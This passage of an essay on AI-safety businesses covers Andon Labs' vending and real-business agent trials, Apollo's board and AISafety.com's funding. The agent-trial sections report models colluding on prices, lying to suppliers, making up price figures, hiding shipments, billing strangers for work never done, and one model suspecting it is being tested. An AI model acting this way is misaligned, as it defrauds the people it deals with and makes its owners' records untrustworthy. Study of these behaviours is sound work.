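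Hobbhahn accepts much of the charge. A company might start by selling safety tests to AI labs, find that the labs will pay more for capability tests and training environments, and get "pulled sideways". People can always argue that the more profitable work will help safety in the long run, and he worries about falling for that argument himself. When a reader objected that good monitors would make AI more profitable, he agreed that they might make commercial applications more effective, but thought they were unlikely to advance frontier capabilities. He answers the larger charge by arguing that purely profit-driven companies would build worse safety products and build them too late. He concedes that nobody has yet verified his hopes for monitoring in practice.

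There is some evidence of the sideways pull. Mehta found that most of the for-profit safety work investors would fund was security software that sits between AI models and their users. By September 2026, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) had reported in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar* that cybersecurity was a bigger concern for startups than existential risk. Some of this security work may also help with advanced AI, but customers would pay for it anyway.

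Non-profits are also subject to commercial influence. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of money from Coefficient Giving depends on two stock-market listings. A charity that relies on such grants has no customers to please, but its funding still depends on how well the AI industry does.

Apollo has tried to protect itself through its board. It became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, in January 2026 and raised money from investors who it says support its mission. It reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations, and it will reserve a second such seat if the board grows to six (Apollo Research, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo holds the first seat. The announcement does not mention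 a veto, so the other two directors could presumably outvote him.

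## What later showed about the research question, the market and the name

### Models that run businesses

Later models have shown that Elverlin was right to drop his theory that language models cannot reason strategically. The best evidence comes from Andon Labs, the startup Lukas Petersson co-founded, which has language models run small businesses and publishes the results.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds wholesalers on the internet, orders by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and the test ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or try to switch the goods, reliable ones go out of business,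 and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, an average of $15,515 at the end of the year. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.3 lost most of its starting money and finished with $35, while Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's score.

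The models that do well use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers. A system that generally could not reason strategically probably couldn't do that. Andon Labs has also tested more than 60 models, including successive versions from the same developer. AISafety.com could not compare successive versions until its last weeks.

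Still, the vending machine is a different problem from the late delivery. Elverlin's example gave the model a procedure and required it to see the procedure's purpose. Andon Labs states the purpose in its instructions, which tell the model that only its final bank balance counts. A model could run the machine well and still turn away a customer with a $50,000 order because the standard delivery date was a few days late.

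### Ability and inclination

Newer models write out much of their reasoning before they act, which makes it easier than it was with GPT-3 to tell whether a model missed an option or saw it and declined it.

Andon Labs has a competitive version of its test in which several models run machines at the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but each gets its own score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Since the newer model could think of forming a cartel, its refusals reflect a difference in inclination.

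Opus 5.5 did lie to suppliers, however. In one run it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and the supplier refused its request to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what a former distributor had charged. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so misremembering a price doesn't count.

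Lying and making money did not consistently go together. GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer, never lied. GPT-6 Sol, which came second with $14,428, was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Grok 4.7, which earned less than either, wrote down a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Ranking these models' strategic ability by how ruthless they were would therefore give the wrong order.

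Elverlin complained that GPT-3 followed a rule its employer would have wanted it to break, but some of the 2026 models break rules that most employers would want followed. This may be partly because their instructions make money the only measure of success, and the same models might behave better under a manager who also cared about honest dealing. Even so, people can no longer take much reassurance from the idea that models lack strategic ability, so more now depends on what the models are inclined to do.

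### Simulations and real customers

Elverlin expected real offices to give messier data than tests like those of ARC Evals (now METR). Andon Labs has worked with both simulated and real businesses, and its experience shows what he would have gained and lost by studying real offices.

A model may recognise a constructed test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings. The model recalled the benchmark's paper, including how it assigned each product a price elasticity and base sales. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt and a test question when a customer complained. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, haggled weakly and came 12th. If suspicion made it cautious, its score is a poor measure of how well it could run a business. A real shared mailbox would have given it less reason to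 be suspicious.

In real businesses, customers can be harder on agents (models that act through software tools) than any simulated supplier. By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and took customers' requests over the messaging service Slack. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls how Wall Street Journal reporters talked one AI-run machine, for which Andon Labs had handled the hardware and software, into giving away its whole inventory.

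In April 2026 the company put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with human staff serving customers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In about a month it made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, although some of that went on setting up. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the odd purchases to the agent forgetting old orders once they no longer fitted into the text it could take in at once.

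Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco had a similar problem, this time with a procedure. Its AI manager, Luna, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder before the dismissal. Elverlin's example assumes that the employee remembers the procedure and has to decide whether to depart from it, which an agent that has forgotten the procedure can't do.

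The latest trial tested whether models could start businesses as well as run them. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each thought up and launched five companies, with names such as Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company had $1,000, a bank account, web hosting and no human help. After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money. Together they had lost $2,742 and made 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost about $203 per business.

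A model that spent nothing would have won this contest, so the ranking is a poor guide to business sense. Few human founders would show a profit after three days either. Astra's refusal to accept websites' terms of service is reminiscent of GPT-3, though. It could be the old fault of following a rule at the expense of the business, or a sensible reluctance to enter contracts without a person's approval. Elverlin would have faced this sort of ambiguity with real office data, where nobody has written down the right answer.

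Another startup ran a similar experiment and saw worse behaviour. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each model had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its service providers blocked them. It then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. Qwen showed a little strategic reasoning by changing its plan when it met an obstacle, but the new plan was fraudulent. Almost all the agents chose to sleep most of the time.

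Together, these trials largely refute the claim that language models cannot reason strategically. But they support the weaker claim that models still run real businesses badly, for reasons that include poor memory and misplaced caution as well as bad judgement.

Research on Cotra's original question, how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, did not need a company. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its grants from May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe a $1,500 grant to Joshua Clymer for computing time. Using a form of sandwiching, he found that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks did not naturally follow them on hard ones, even when they very probably had the knowledge. The experiment cost the fund far less than AISafety.com had and was much closer to what Cotra had asked for.

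### The market

Microsoft began selling Copilot, the competitor Elverlin had feared, to large companies in November 2023 for $30 per user per month. At that price, the $1,300 a month that his client had paid for the document checker would have bought Copilot for 43 employees. Copilot did not replace a mail sorter, but his worry was reasonable, because a small supplier would have had to explain why its one function deserved a separate contract. He had closed the business by then, so his forecast was never really tested. If the client had signed in March 2023, the company would have had more than seven months before Copilot went on sale.

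Better models have not solved office automation either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capabilities. Sorting mail is easier than most of what a research institute does, and a current model might handle it well. But Hong's result suggests there is still work for people who can fit a model to one client's needs, which was the advantage Elverlin thought he had over Microsoft.

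Unlike AISafety.com, Andon Labs sells mainly to researchers. Petersson writes that its first idea failed, but that it had revenue three weeks after changing course, largely because people in AI safety introduced it to a customer. Petersson's answer to the small market is to charge more, since customers with a new kind of problem have few other suppliers. These customers want to know how models behave, so Andon Labs can sell its findings directly, whereas AISafety.com had to sell a mail sorter first and hope to learn something from it.

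Elverlin knew some of the people who might have bought such findings, including Paul Christiano, a past guest of the reading group who had founded the organisation in which ARC Evals began. But it is doubtful whether many researchers would have paid for this kind of work in 2022, and Elverlin would have had to give up his secrecy. Andon Labs depends on publicity. It has also announced that it is opening up its platform, Pion, which Faisal describes as a place for autonomous companies. Encouraging people to build such companies is close to what Elverlin was trying to avoid.

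### The name

A year after Elverlin predicted a pivot, AISafety.com reappeared as the name of the resource directory, which was unrelated to office automation. The reading group continued alongside it.

The team described the site as a list of lists, which community members would keep up to date. Melissa Samworth designed it, Bryce Robertson worked on the listings, and the launch announcement credits 18 other people as volunteers. Elverlin paid for it himself, and the project did not accept donations. One reader, asked how likely they were to use the site, said they already knew most of what was on it but estimated a 90% chance that they would send it to somebody else.

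The directory suited Elverlin's scruples far better than the startup had. It had to attract attention to be useful, but a well-known list of AI safety courses does little to advance AI capabilities. The directory also did not need approval from a procurement department.

Its later funding came through Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that builds and maintains websites and other services for people in AI safety. Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund gave this organisation $99,330 for a year to cover 1.25 full-time-equivalent staff, internet domains and other costs. Robertson was already working there full-time as a volunteer and wanted a paid position. Two of the fund managers who examined the application closely were not convinced. Some feared that the organisation was running too many projects, about 15 in all, and that newcomers who saw its work first might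 think less of the field. The fund approved the grant by vote. Their report does not name AISafety.com among the projects.

The connection is explicit in the records of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to donors such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund lists $91,000 for Alignment Ecosystem Development in 2025. For 2026 it lists $150,000 from Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz for general support of the same organisation, under the name AISafety.com. An unfinished version of *About us* gives a budget of about $100,000 a year, which is about what the startup had for its whole 18 months. It also lists one full-time and one part-time salary and more than 30 volunteers.

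Robert Miles, who had left the startup early, also did better with charitable funding. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him $121,575 for a year of work on his YouTube videos, an online community and a large collection of answers to questions about AI safety. That grant was larger than the total Elverlin and the fund had put into AISafety.com. Miles's typical video drew 100,000 to 200,000 views.

*New homepage for AI safety resources* describes a later redesign of the directory, whose old version "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user". The team had interviewed regular visitors and learned that many knew of only one or two of the ten pages, though they often found the others useful once shown them. The new homepage directs people to the page most relevant to them. A volunteer at AI Safety Quest, which holds guidance calls for newcomers, commented that its guides shared the site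 more often than any other resource. This is modest evidence of use, but more than there ever was for the startup's second product.

In April 2026 the site added an eleventh page, for people who want to start AI safety organisations. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the research training programme MATS, had suggested it because he kept sending the same links to prospective founders. According to *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, the field seems to be held back partly by a lack of organisations. The page lists incubators, venture capital firms, articles, tools and fiscal sponsors, which are charities that receive grants on behalf of projects without charitable status. A founder in Elverlin's position could use it to look for money and advice, but would still have to find a customer.
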